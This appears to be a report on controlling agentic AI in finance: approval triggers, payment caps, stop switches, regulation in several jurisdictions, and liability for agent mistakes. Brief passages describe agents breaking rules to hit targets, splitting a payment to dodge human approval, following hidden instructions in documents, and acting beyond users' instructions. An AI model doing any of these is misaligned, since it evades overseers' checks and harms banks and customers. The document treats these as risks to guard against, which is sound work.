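The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, published its final guidance on AI in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Board strengthened its advice on agents after consulting on a June draft, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026). It also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "virtual employees".

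Approval triggers are only one of the limits a firm needs:

| Failure | Useful limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fault repeats at high speed | Caps per transaction and per day; an automatic stop | Many small errors below the caps |
| The agent breaks a rule to reach a target | Software that enforces the rule; a second approval above a threshold; an audit log the agent can't edit | False statements that no software can check |
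| A document contains hidden instructions | Least necessary access; delayed settlement | A false amount that looks normal |
| Cheating spreads between agents | Separate memories; one cap for all agents together; a stop switch for the whole group | Bad entries left in shared records |
| Agents at many firms trade alike | Limits on positions; a manual fallback | Losses caused by other firms' sales |

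In an earlier example, a daily limit cut an agent's largest possible loss by more than 90%. How well such a limit works also depends on when it resets and how many agents share it. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay suppliers under live monitoring. Payment software that the agent can't change rejects any payment above $10,000 and blocks further payments once the day's total reaches $50,000. A person checks each day's payments at nine the next morning.

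The agent makes 30 payments an hour for eight hours a day. With only the cap per payment, it could lose 30 × 8 × $10,000 = $2.4m before the check. The daily cap reduces this to $50,000, but only if the agent makes no more payments until the check is finished:

| Arrangement | Largest possible loss before the check |
|---|---|
| $10,000 cap per payment, no daily cap | $2.4m |
| Both caps, and no new payments until the check | $50,000 |
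| Both caps, but the daily cap resets at midnight and the agent starts before nine | $100,000 |
| The same, from Friday to Monday's check | $200,000 |
| Both caps and no new payments until the check, but 20 agents each have their own daily cap | $1m |

The bank can close these gaps by renewing the daily allowance only after someone has completed the check, and by applying the cap to all its agents combined. Knight lacked an effective limit that covered the whole firm.

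The $50,000 limit also depends on the check finding the problem. If each morning's check has a 60% chance of finding it, the loss can continue for an average of 1.7 days (1 ÷ 0.6), or about $83,000.

Payments above $10,000 need a second approval from a person. An agent might avoid this by splitting an $18,000 invoice into two payments of $9,000, either because it is following hidden instructions or because approvals slow it down. The software should therefore add up all payments to the same recipient over several days.

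A cap must also leave room for normal work. If the bank usually pays suppliers $35,000 a day, a $50,000 cap will rarely block a routine payment. If it usually pays $400,000, staff will face constant requests to raise the cap and may start approving them without checking. In that case, the bank should let the agent handle only part of the payments.

**Delayed settlement.** If the bank holds the agent's payments until after the morning check, a supervisor can cancel a wrong one before any money leaves. People monitoring an agent live often have no practical way to step in, and the delay gives them one. It matters little when an invoice is due in 30 days, but it defeats the purpose of an instant payment. It doesn't help with share trades either, because the firm is committed to the price once it makes the trade, even though money and shares change hands later.

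A stop switch should work without the agent's cooperation, by disabling its login and cancelling its pending orders. Several people on each shift should have the authority to use it, because at Knight's average rate of loss, ten minutes spent looking for the right person would have cost about $100m. Some stops should also be automatic, such as when outgoing orders far exceed incoming ones, because sending a warning isn't enough, as Knight's 97 emails show.

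The bank should test the switch on the live system at a quiet time and measure the time until the last action stops. A test may show, for example, that disabling the login leaves 200 payments waiting in another system, which sends them anyway.

Stopping an agent can itself cause losses. If a trading agent has bought shares but not yet made the trade that protects the firm against a fall in their price, someone has to make that trade manually. The firm needs staff who know how to do this, an up-to-date list of open positions, and a way to trade that doesn't depend on the agent or its supplier.

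*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) describes an August letter in which Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, urged firms to prepare for disruption at many firms at once or in technology they share. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. US regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. If a supplier's failure stops its agents at every bank, a fallback that relies on another of its agents will fail too.

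### Loans that go wrong slowly

Daily checks work less well for loans, because a fraudulent loan can look like a good one until repayments stop. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for financial decisions, says banks and insurers often start by automating a narrow group of simple cases. In Adam Mills's *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (2026), he says a firm can automate more decisions while its results get worse, if the system starts "approving bad loans or paying claims it shouldn't".

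In a hypothetical example, an agent can issue loans of up to $5,000 without prior approval. Criminals discover that it accepts a certain forged payslip and take out ten $5,000 loans each working day. The first repayments fall due after 60 working days, by which time the bank has lent them $3m (10 × $5,000 × 60). A daily cap on total lending wouldn't prevent this if the fraudulent loans fit within it.

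Limiting loans that share a feature could help. For example, if the software allows only five loans a week to people who name the same employer, the criminals can borrow at most $300,000 in those 12 weeks using one employer's name. They could get around this by inventing more employers, so the bank also needs random checks. If staff call the employers of a random 5% of borrowers each day, and a call always exposes a forgery, the chance of catching at least one of the day's ten forgeries is 40%. Over a five-day week it is 92%. The bank would probably discover the fraud within a week, after lending the criminals about $250,000 or less instead of $3m.

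The bank should also monitor the agent's approval rate and how often staff overrule its decisions. If the approval rate rises from 60% to 75% in a month with no change in the applicants, someone should find out why before the loans fall due. The bank should handle refusals separately because it has to give applicants its reasons.

### Customers' own agents

In autumn 2026, several US banks restricted their customers' AI agents. A customer might give an AI assistant a bank username and password and ask it to pay bills. The assistant can then do nearly everything the customer can, which is far more access than it needs.

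On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that unrestricted access by outside agents would put the bank and its clients at risk, according to Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Bank of America and Citi also restricted agents and that Morgan Stanley began blocking them. People familiar with the matter told Mills that some agents appeared to act beyond their users' instructions, and that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

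A bank can't apply a special payment cap to an agent it can't tell apart from the customer. Most banks therefore allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. For customers who want an agent to pay bills, banks could offer a separate login for the agent, with its own payment cap and a list of approved recipients. The customer could cancel that login without changing the main password.

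## What financial regulators ask of firms that use agents

Few financial rules mention AI agents, so the US banks that restricted their customers' agents in autumn 2026 were mostly following their own policies. No general rule in the US, the UK, the EU or Singapore requires a person to approve everything an agent does. Some laws do require a person to approve or review particular items, whether a person or an agent prepared them. Firms remain responsible for complying with the law when an agent does the work.

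A regulator can penalise a firm that breaches a binding duty, such as the duty to file a suspicious activity report on time. Guidance describes what the regulator considers sound practice, but a firm may choose a different approach. The difference is smaller in practice, because banks typically follow guidance closely even when it isn't legally binding (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). A bank that ignored guidance would also find it harder to defend itself if its agent broke a binding rule.

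### United States: model-risk guidance that leaves agents out

Large US banks used to validate their models under SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

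The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. If a US bank ran a system like the one OCBC uses to find money mules, the guidance would cover the statistical model that scores the accounts but not the language model that explains the scores. The bank would have to set its own standard for testing the explanations.

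The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the OCC says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance.

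Banks still have to control their agents. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* says that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for systems outside the guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) makes the same point and attributes the exclusion to technology changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. But the footnote doesn't specify how many cases a bank should test or when a person should approve the results. According to American Banker, the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of these concerns themselves.

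In April, the agencies also promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. They had apparently not published it by early December. Such a request only collects views, so any guidance based on it is probably still some way off.

Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a non-binding framework that ties controls to potential harm.

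Guidance on suppliers may matter more to banks that buy agents. The agencies proposed a new version in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### US duties that already apply

Brokers have the most detailed duties to supervise. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, whether a person or an agent does the work. A licensed supervisor, called a registered principal, must review the firm's transactions and keep written evidence of the review. FINRA lets firms focus this review on the riskiest transactions and do it after the trade. An agent may therefore trade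 without prior approval, as long as the broker supervises it and has the controls that the market access rule requires.

FINRA is stricter about marketing. A registered principal generally has to approve written material before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. General market commentary is exempt from this approval unless it makes a financial or investment recommendation, but the firm still has to supervise it. If an agent drafts a letter recommending a fund to 3,000 clients, a principal has to approve it first. If the agent instead writes 3,000 substantially different emails, each to one client, they count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. An agent can write individual emails almost as easily as a mass mailing, so a firm could send far more text that no supervisor has read.

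FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, go beyond what the user intended, and work in several steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do, and how to restrict them. The report creates no new duties.

How long a firm must keep records of an agent's work depends on the type of record. Under SEC rules, brokers generally have to keep business communications for three years and ledgers for six. Suppose an agent posts a correction to a broker's ledger, and the agent's supplier deletes the audit log after 90 days. Five years later, the broker would still have the entry but couldn't show why the agent made it. It is safer to keep the audit log for as long as the record it explains.

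US law also requires each bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a designated compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. It doesn't require a person to review every alert, so an agent could in principle close some on its own. But the bank remains responsible for filing suspicious activity reports, and must keep each report and its supporting documents for five years. The OCC has withdrawn its 2021 statement on the models used in these programmes, but the independent testing requirement still applies. A reasonable test of an agent that closes alerts would be for someone outside the compliance team to reinvestigate a sample of the alerts it closed.

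Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it has to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The rule applies equally to decisions made by people and by machines, and it does not require a person to make the decision.

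The reasons must also describe the factors that the lender actually considered. An agent that writes a plausible explanation after the decision could put the lender in breach of the rule even if the refusal was sound. The lender can test for this with the method Torres and colleagues used on money-laundering alerts. For example, if the agent gives too much debt as the reason, the lender can lower the debt in a copy of the file and see whether the agent still refuses.

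US law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign a certification for each quarterly and annual report, stating among other things that they have reviewed it. They don't have to approve every ledger entry, so the law leaves open how much of the month-end close an agent may do alone.

### State examiners and attorneys general

On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide to help state examiners assess AI. It covers state-chartered banks and other financial firms that need a state licence, according to Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

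PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) points out that the state guide covers generative AI, while the federal model-risk guidance does not. The state guide could be especially useful to smaller banks, since the federal agencies aimed their guidance mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is an aid for examiners, not a set of rules for firms, but a bank can use its questions to prepare for an examination.

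A week later, 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states and territories, asked Congress to regulate AI. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), they wrote after incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and warned of a threat to the financial system. They want federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and experienced safety leaders whose decisions don't depend on profit. They also want countries to cooperate on the pace of development and states to keep their own AI laws.

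*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the attorneys general's appeal to Congress with the federal banking agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance. The contrast is real, but the attorneys general mainly want Congress to regulate AI developers, and none of their listed demands would require a bank to approve its agents' actions.

### United Kingdom: existing rules for AI that acts

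The UK has no AI-specific rulebook for finance. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) explains that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, applies its general rules whatever technology a firm uses. They require firms to manage risks, communicate clearly with customers and handle complaints. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If an agent gives thousands of customers misleading information, the firm may have breached these rules even if a person approved every message.

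The rules make named senior managers accountable for their areas, including the agents used there, but don't specify when a person has to approve an agent's action. UK data protection law also lets people contest a significant, fully automated decision by a firm, such as a loan refusal, and have a person review it.

In July 2026, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. In a passage quoted by Banking Dive, Mills wrote that as AI "moves from recommending to acting", risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. The earlier example of ten funds whose agents misread the same announcement illustrates this shift. The review therefore recommends that the FCA consider whether it needs new powers to deal with risks that it can't see by supervising one firm at a time.

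The review also says that firms should manage the terms on which outside systems can read data, start actions and trigger work inside the firm. These systems would include customers' own agents. The review recommends no new AI-specific regulation, but it says that firms need more clarity about how existing rules apply as AI becomes more autonomous.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had complained about that lack of clarity in January. According to Latham & Watkins, it accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee called for stress tests specific to AI, and for practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI. It also wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical suppliers, which would bring them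 under direct oversight.

The regulators rejected the criticism but are acting on the recommendations. The FCA plans to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The FCA and the Bank of England have explained their plans for stress tests, and the Treasury designated the first critical suppliers in July. The FCA also lets firms test AI products under its supervision and expects to report on the second group of tests in early 2027. Of these measures, the FCA's examples of good and poor practice may become the most useful for deciding when a person should approve an agent's work, but they will not be binding.

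### European Union: a duty to oversee some agents from 2027

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, which an annex lists by purpose. In finance, these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

The entry on creditworthiness expressly exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, although commentary often treats them as high-risk too. The list also leaves out company credit assessments and banks' own monitoring for money laundering. The high-risk rules therefore usually do not cover an agent that assesses a loan to a limited company, but they probably do cover one that assesses a sole trader, because a sole trader is an individual.

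The exemption depends on what the bank uses the system for. For example, a bank might have an agent score loan applications for signs of forged documents, then later use the same score to set applicants' credit limits. The agent would then be helping to assess creditworthiness, and the bank could no longer rely on the exemption.

A system on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. An agent that converts payslips into a standard format might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, so an agent that uses the payslips to predict whether an applicant will repay would still be high-risk.

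The oversight rule requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight must also suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

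The Act doesn't require a person to approve each credit decision, so a lender could probably comply through live monitoring. The person monitoring would still need a practical way to step in, which is difficult if the agent refuses hundreds of applications an hour. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

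A political deal of 7 May 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to RiskTemplate's *AI Risk & Governance*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and set a date of 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The 2028 date concerns AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, so it will rarely matter to a bank.

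EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender may make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The restriction may therefore still apply when a loan officer signs each decision but always follows the score.

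### Singapore: oversight in proportion to risk

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft covers all financial institutions and explicitly includes generative AI and agents, unlike the US model-risk guidance. Under the draft, a firm's board and senior management are responsible for overseeing AI risk, and the firm should keep an inventory of its AI.

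Under the draft, a firm would rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how strictly the firm must test, monitor and oversee the system. An agent that corrects addresses for staff to approve would rate low on reliance, and one that closes money-laundering alerts unaided would rate high. The firm could choose whether a person approves each action or monitors the agent.

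The Authority's guidelines are not binding law, but it can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. The draft would give firms 12 months to adjust after the final version comes out. Firms should check the final wording before relying on the details here.

### Should regulators require a person to approve each action?

People in this debate mainly disagree about whether regulators should set specific requirements, including when a person must approve an agent's actions, or let firms decide and then judge them by the results. Few want a person to approve every step an agent takes.

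The UK's Treasury Committee and the US attorneys general both want firmer requirements, but of different kinds. The Financial Stability Board wants firms to set clear triggers for human approval, though its guidance isn't binding. Others want examiners to have more power to enforce existing rules. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks.

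The best argument for strict requirements is that supervisors can't judge a firm by results they never see. In the earlier example of 10,000 money-laundering alerts, the agent wrongly closed 20 suspicious cases, and the bank might never have discovered any of them. Most of the harm would fall on the victims of the original crimes, so the bank would have little financial reason to look. A rule that a person must approve each closure applies from the first day. It also gives investigators a reason to refuse when managers want to remove the check to save money.

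Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk AI (Campbell (2026), *Bowman*). CBA (2025), the trade group for US consumer banks, argues that existing federal rules can accommodate AI, though it wants banks and examiners to share a clear understanding of what regulators expect. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, thinks examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely (Harker (2026), *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). In a review, Sheldon Mills also favours adapting existing rules, but sees more need for change than the banks do.

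The best argument for this approach is that human approval stops working when there are too many actions to check. If a rule required a person to spend 30 seconds approving what Claude did with each of Barclays's 120,000 daily client emails, the bank would need 1,000 hours of review a day, or about 167 people working six hours each. If it had only 40 reviewers, they would have about seven seconds per email. They would then approve actions without much checking, and the rule could give managers a reason to neglect payment caps and other limits that work better.

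The case for requiring human approval depends on whether somebody will notice an agent's errors in time. Wrong supplier payments soon come to light, so a supervisor can judge a payments agent by its losses, provided a cap keeps them small. Wrongly closed alerts and unlawful loan refusals can stay hidden for years, so the case for requiring approval is much stronger there, at least until a bank has good evidence from independent rechecks.

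A rule that only requires reviewers to approve an agent's work is too weak, because it doesn't require banks to show how many errors the reviewers catch. Regulators could require banks to plant known errors in the review queue and report what share their reviewers find at each level of severity. Regulators would then have a firm requirement and still judge banks by results. It would also add costs, and banks could inflate their scores by planting easy errors.

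| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | Not binding; excludes agents | Nothing specific |
| US broker rules | Binding | Review transactions by risk; approve most promotional mass mailings to retail investors in advance |
| US money-laundering rules | Binding | Be accountable as compliance officer; test the programme independently |
| US credit refusals | Binding | Nothing specific; the lender must give the true, specific reasons |
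| US company accounts | Binding | Review and certify each quarterly and annual report |
| State examiners' guide | Aid for examiners | No binding duty |
| UK financial rules | Binding; not specific to AI | Be accountable as senior manager |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring of individuals | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Monitor, with the ability to override and stop the system |
| UK and EU data protection law | Binding | Review certain automated decisions if the customer asks |
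| Singapore's AI guidelines | Draft of November 2025; not binding law | Oversee in proportion to risk; board and senior managers accountable |

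## Who is liable when an agent makes a costly mistake

A regulator can fine a bank for overseeing an agent badly, but the fine doesn't replace the money the agent lost. Suppose a client tells its bank to pay $2m to a builder. The bank's agent picks another company with almost the same name, and an employee approves the payment. The recipient spends the money and goes bankrupt, so someone else has to bear the loss.

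### The agent can't be the defendant

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for someone else. An AI agent is neither, and it can't own property, so a court can't make it pay damages. US courts have to attribute its transactions to a user, developer, operator or other legal person, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

English law starts from the same point. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm from AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises it. The statement is not binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, but courts have cited the group's earlier statements on other technologies.

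Under vicarious liability, an employer normally has to pay for an employee's careless work even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks this rule can't apply to an AI system, because there is no person whose wrong the employer could answer for. A client who sues for negligence therefore has to show that a person was careless, for example by launching the agent untested, which may not be hard. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or user would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That exception is unlikely to cover a payment to the wrong company, which any bank can foresee.

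*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

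The ruling supports the view that a firm can't treat its software as a separate entity. It applies less well to the $2m payment because it is not a court decision, as *Business Law Today* points out, and it concerned a false statement to a consumer rather than an action. Air Canada also claimed that its contract protected it but never produced the relevant terms. A bank with a carefully drafted contract and a corporate client might have a stronger defence.

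A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people and firms that build, change or use AI from defending themselves by blaming the system, according to PYMNTS. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

### The firm and its client

For the $2m payment, the client may not have to prove carelessness. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states apply to business wire transfers, a client doesn't have to pay for a transfer that its bank sent to someone other than the recipient the client named. The bank has to recover the money or bear the loss. The result could differ if the client had supplied the wrong account number.

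A bank can usually reclaim money it paid by mistake, but this can take years. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8m of interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $894m. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders refused to return about $500m. A court let them keep it in 2021, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022. The case involved no AI, but the same law would apply if an agent had prepared the payment. In the invented case, the recipient is bankrupt, so a right to reclaim the money is worth little.

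For analysis and advice, a firm usually promises reasonable care rather than a correct result. The Taskforce says that professionals may be negligent if they use an unsuitable model or fail to test its output properly. They may also be negligent if they don't use AI when a competent colleague would have. There is a US precedent for this from 1932, when an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have received storm warnings, even though few tugs had them. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a firm that follows it can still be negligent.

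Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a phone call to confirm a recipient costs $15 and always exposes an error. If an agent sends one in 50,000 payments of $2m to the wrong company, each call prevents an average loss of $40, so skipping it is careless. If a better agent makes this mistake once in 200,000 payments, the average loss is $10 and skipping the call becomes reasonable. Courts rarely apply the test this literally, but a bank that has never measured its agent's error rate can't use it to argue that skipping the call was reasonable.

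Many disputes over bad work will end in a refund rather than a court judgment. In 2025, Deloitte Australia repaid the last instalment of its fee, on a contract worth about A$440,000, for a government report that cited papers that don't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. The refund set no legal precedent, and it returned part of a fee rather than compensating for a loss. If a client overpaid by $400m for a company because of an error in an agent's valuation, a refund of the adviser's fee would cover little of the loss.

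### When the customer's own agent makes the mistake

Major US banks are changing their terms to make customers fully liable for wrong transfers by the customers' own AI assistants, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether these terms are unfair.

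The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what US consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers, and a bank's terms can't waive that protection. But the limit generally doesn't apply when a customer gives a card or password to another person who then misuses it. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that consumers may therefore lose the protection when they use agents. Its members would benefit from that reading, and an obvious counterargument is that an AI agent isn't a "person". Lawyers expect lawsuits to test the point, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

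### The firm and its regulator

A bank can pay a supplier to run an agent, but the bank and its senior managers keep their regulatory duties. The FCA reminded firms of this when it released *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A contract that makes the supplier responsible for errors can help a bank recover money, but it doesn't bind the bank's customers or regulators.

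In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT system run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their money. Regulators fined TSB £48.65m in 2022, and the bank also paid customers £32.7m in compensation. An AI agent's failure could lead to the same kind of case, because the regulators faulted how TSB planned the move and supervised its supplier.

Recent US cases also concern human decisions about software:

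| Case | What went wrong | Outcome | How far it carries over to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma, investment manager (January 2025) | The firm knew for years that staff could alter its trading models without proper controls | $90m in penalties; $165m repaid to clients | Closely, for known weaknesses that a firm leaves in place |
| Earnest, student lender (July 2025) | Massachusetts alleged that the firm had not tested its AI lending model for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants | $2.5m settlement | Closely, for agents that assess loans |
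| Perplexity, AI developer (March 2026) | Its shopping agent logged into users' Amazon accounts | Temporary court order against the agent | Partly; the dispute is about access, not a mistake |

None of these cases involves an autonomous agent that lost a financial client's money. Few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts, so predictions about how judges will treat such an agent are based on older law.

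### The senior manager

UK regulators can also fine or ban a senior manager for a breach in that manager's area, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. A manager who took those steps has a defence even if the agent failed badly. *Future State* (2026), from Kroll, a consultancy that sells governance advice, overstates the risk when it warns that the FCA will hold a designated manager personally accountable for an algorithm's failure.

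In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its supplier properly. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without investigating enough. A manager who accepts an AI developer's test scores without testing the agent on the bank's own work would be in a similar position.

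The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case. A manager approves an AI tool that tested well, having been told that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts decision time from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but calls the matter arguable.

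Liability probably depends on what happened after launch. If the tool handles 40,000 customers a year, a 5% error rate affects 2,000 people. A manager who found the problem after 50 cases and stopped the tool has a good defence, but one who learned of it from complaints a year later doesn't, even if the decision to launch was sensible.

Firms have asked for more guidance on this. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, wants clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" (Brusnahan, *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*). In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. It warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says the examples do little to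 clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

A fine on a manager goes to the authorities, so it would do nothing to reduce the bank's $2m loss.

### The employee who approved the payment

If the employee approved the payment carelessly, the bank is liable, as it would be for any other bad work. The employee is unlikely to have $2m and would realistically face a warning, dismissal or a mark on their professional record.

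Critics object that an approver without real control becomes a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often take the blame for automated systems they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Suppose an employee must approve 240 payments in a six-hour day, or one every 90 seconds, and the screen for a mistaken payment shows a plausible company name and the right amount. Almost anyone would approve it. Dismissing the employee would leave the next approver with the same 90 seconds and let managers present a signature as proof that the bank controlled the agent.

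Supporters of named responsibility reply that people spend money on checks when they will personally answer for failures. There is some evidence for this. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the senior managers' rules had improved individuals' behaviour. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey didn't measure whether they made fewer mistakes. Fear of personal liability could also be discouraging firms from adopting AI, according to evidence given to the UK's Treasury Committee.

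The reply is convincing for the executive who decides how many reviewers to hire and what the agent may do, but not for the approver, who controls neither. A bank should therefore hold approvers responsible only for checks they had the time, information and authority to make. An employee who had time to make a call to the builder that the bank's procedure required, but didn't, fairly bears some blame. If the workload made the call impossible, whoever set the workload is responsible.

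### The supplier

The bank may be able to recover some of the $2m from the company that sold it the agent. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing losses between companies that supply and use AI. Those contracts typically cap the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, according to American Banker. Under that cap, if the bank pays $25,000 a month, it can recover at most $300,000, and only if it can show that the supplier broke the contract.

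Suppliers have good reason to insist on liability caps, because one faulty update can cause losses at many customers on the same day. If 200 banks each lost $2m, the supplier would owe $400m without a cap. A bank can still negotiate a higher cap. If it puts the chance of a $2m loss at 1% a year, raising the cap from $300,000 to $2m is worth at most about $17,000 a year to it (1% × $1.7m).

The company that developed the underlying language model is even less likely to pay compensation. The Taskforce thinks negligence claims are more likely to succeed against developers of narrow applications, such as a payments agent, than against developers of general-purpose models that customers use in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways.

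Product liability law doesn't fill the gap. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with some exclusions for property and data used professionally. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the $2m or a customer's savings that a faulty agent sends to the wrong account.

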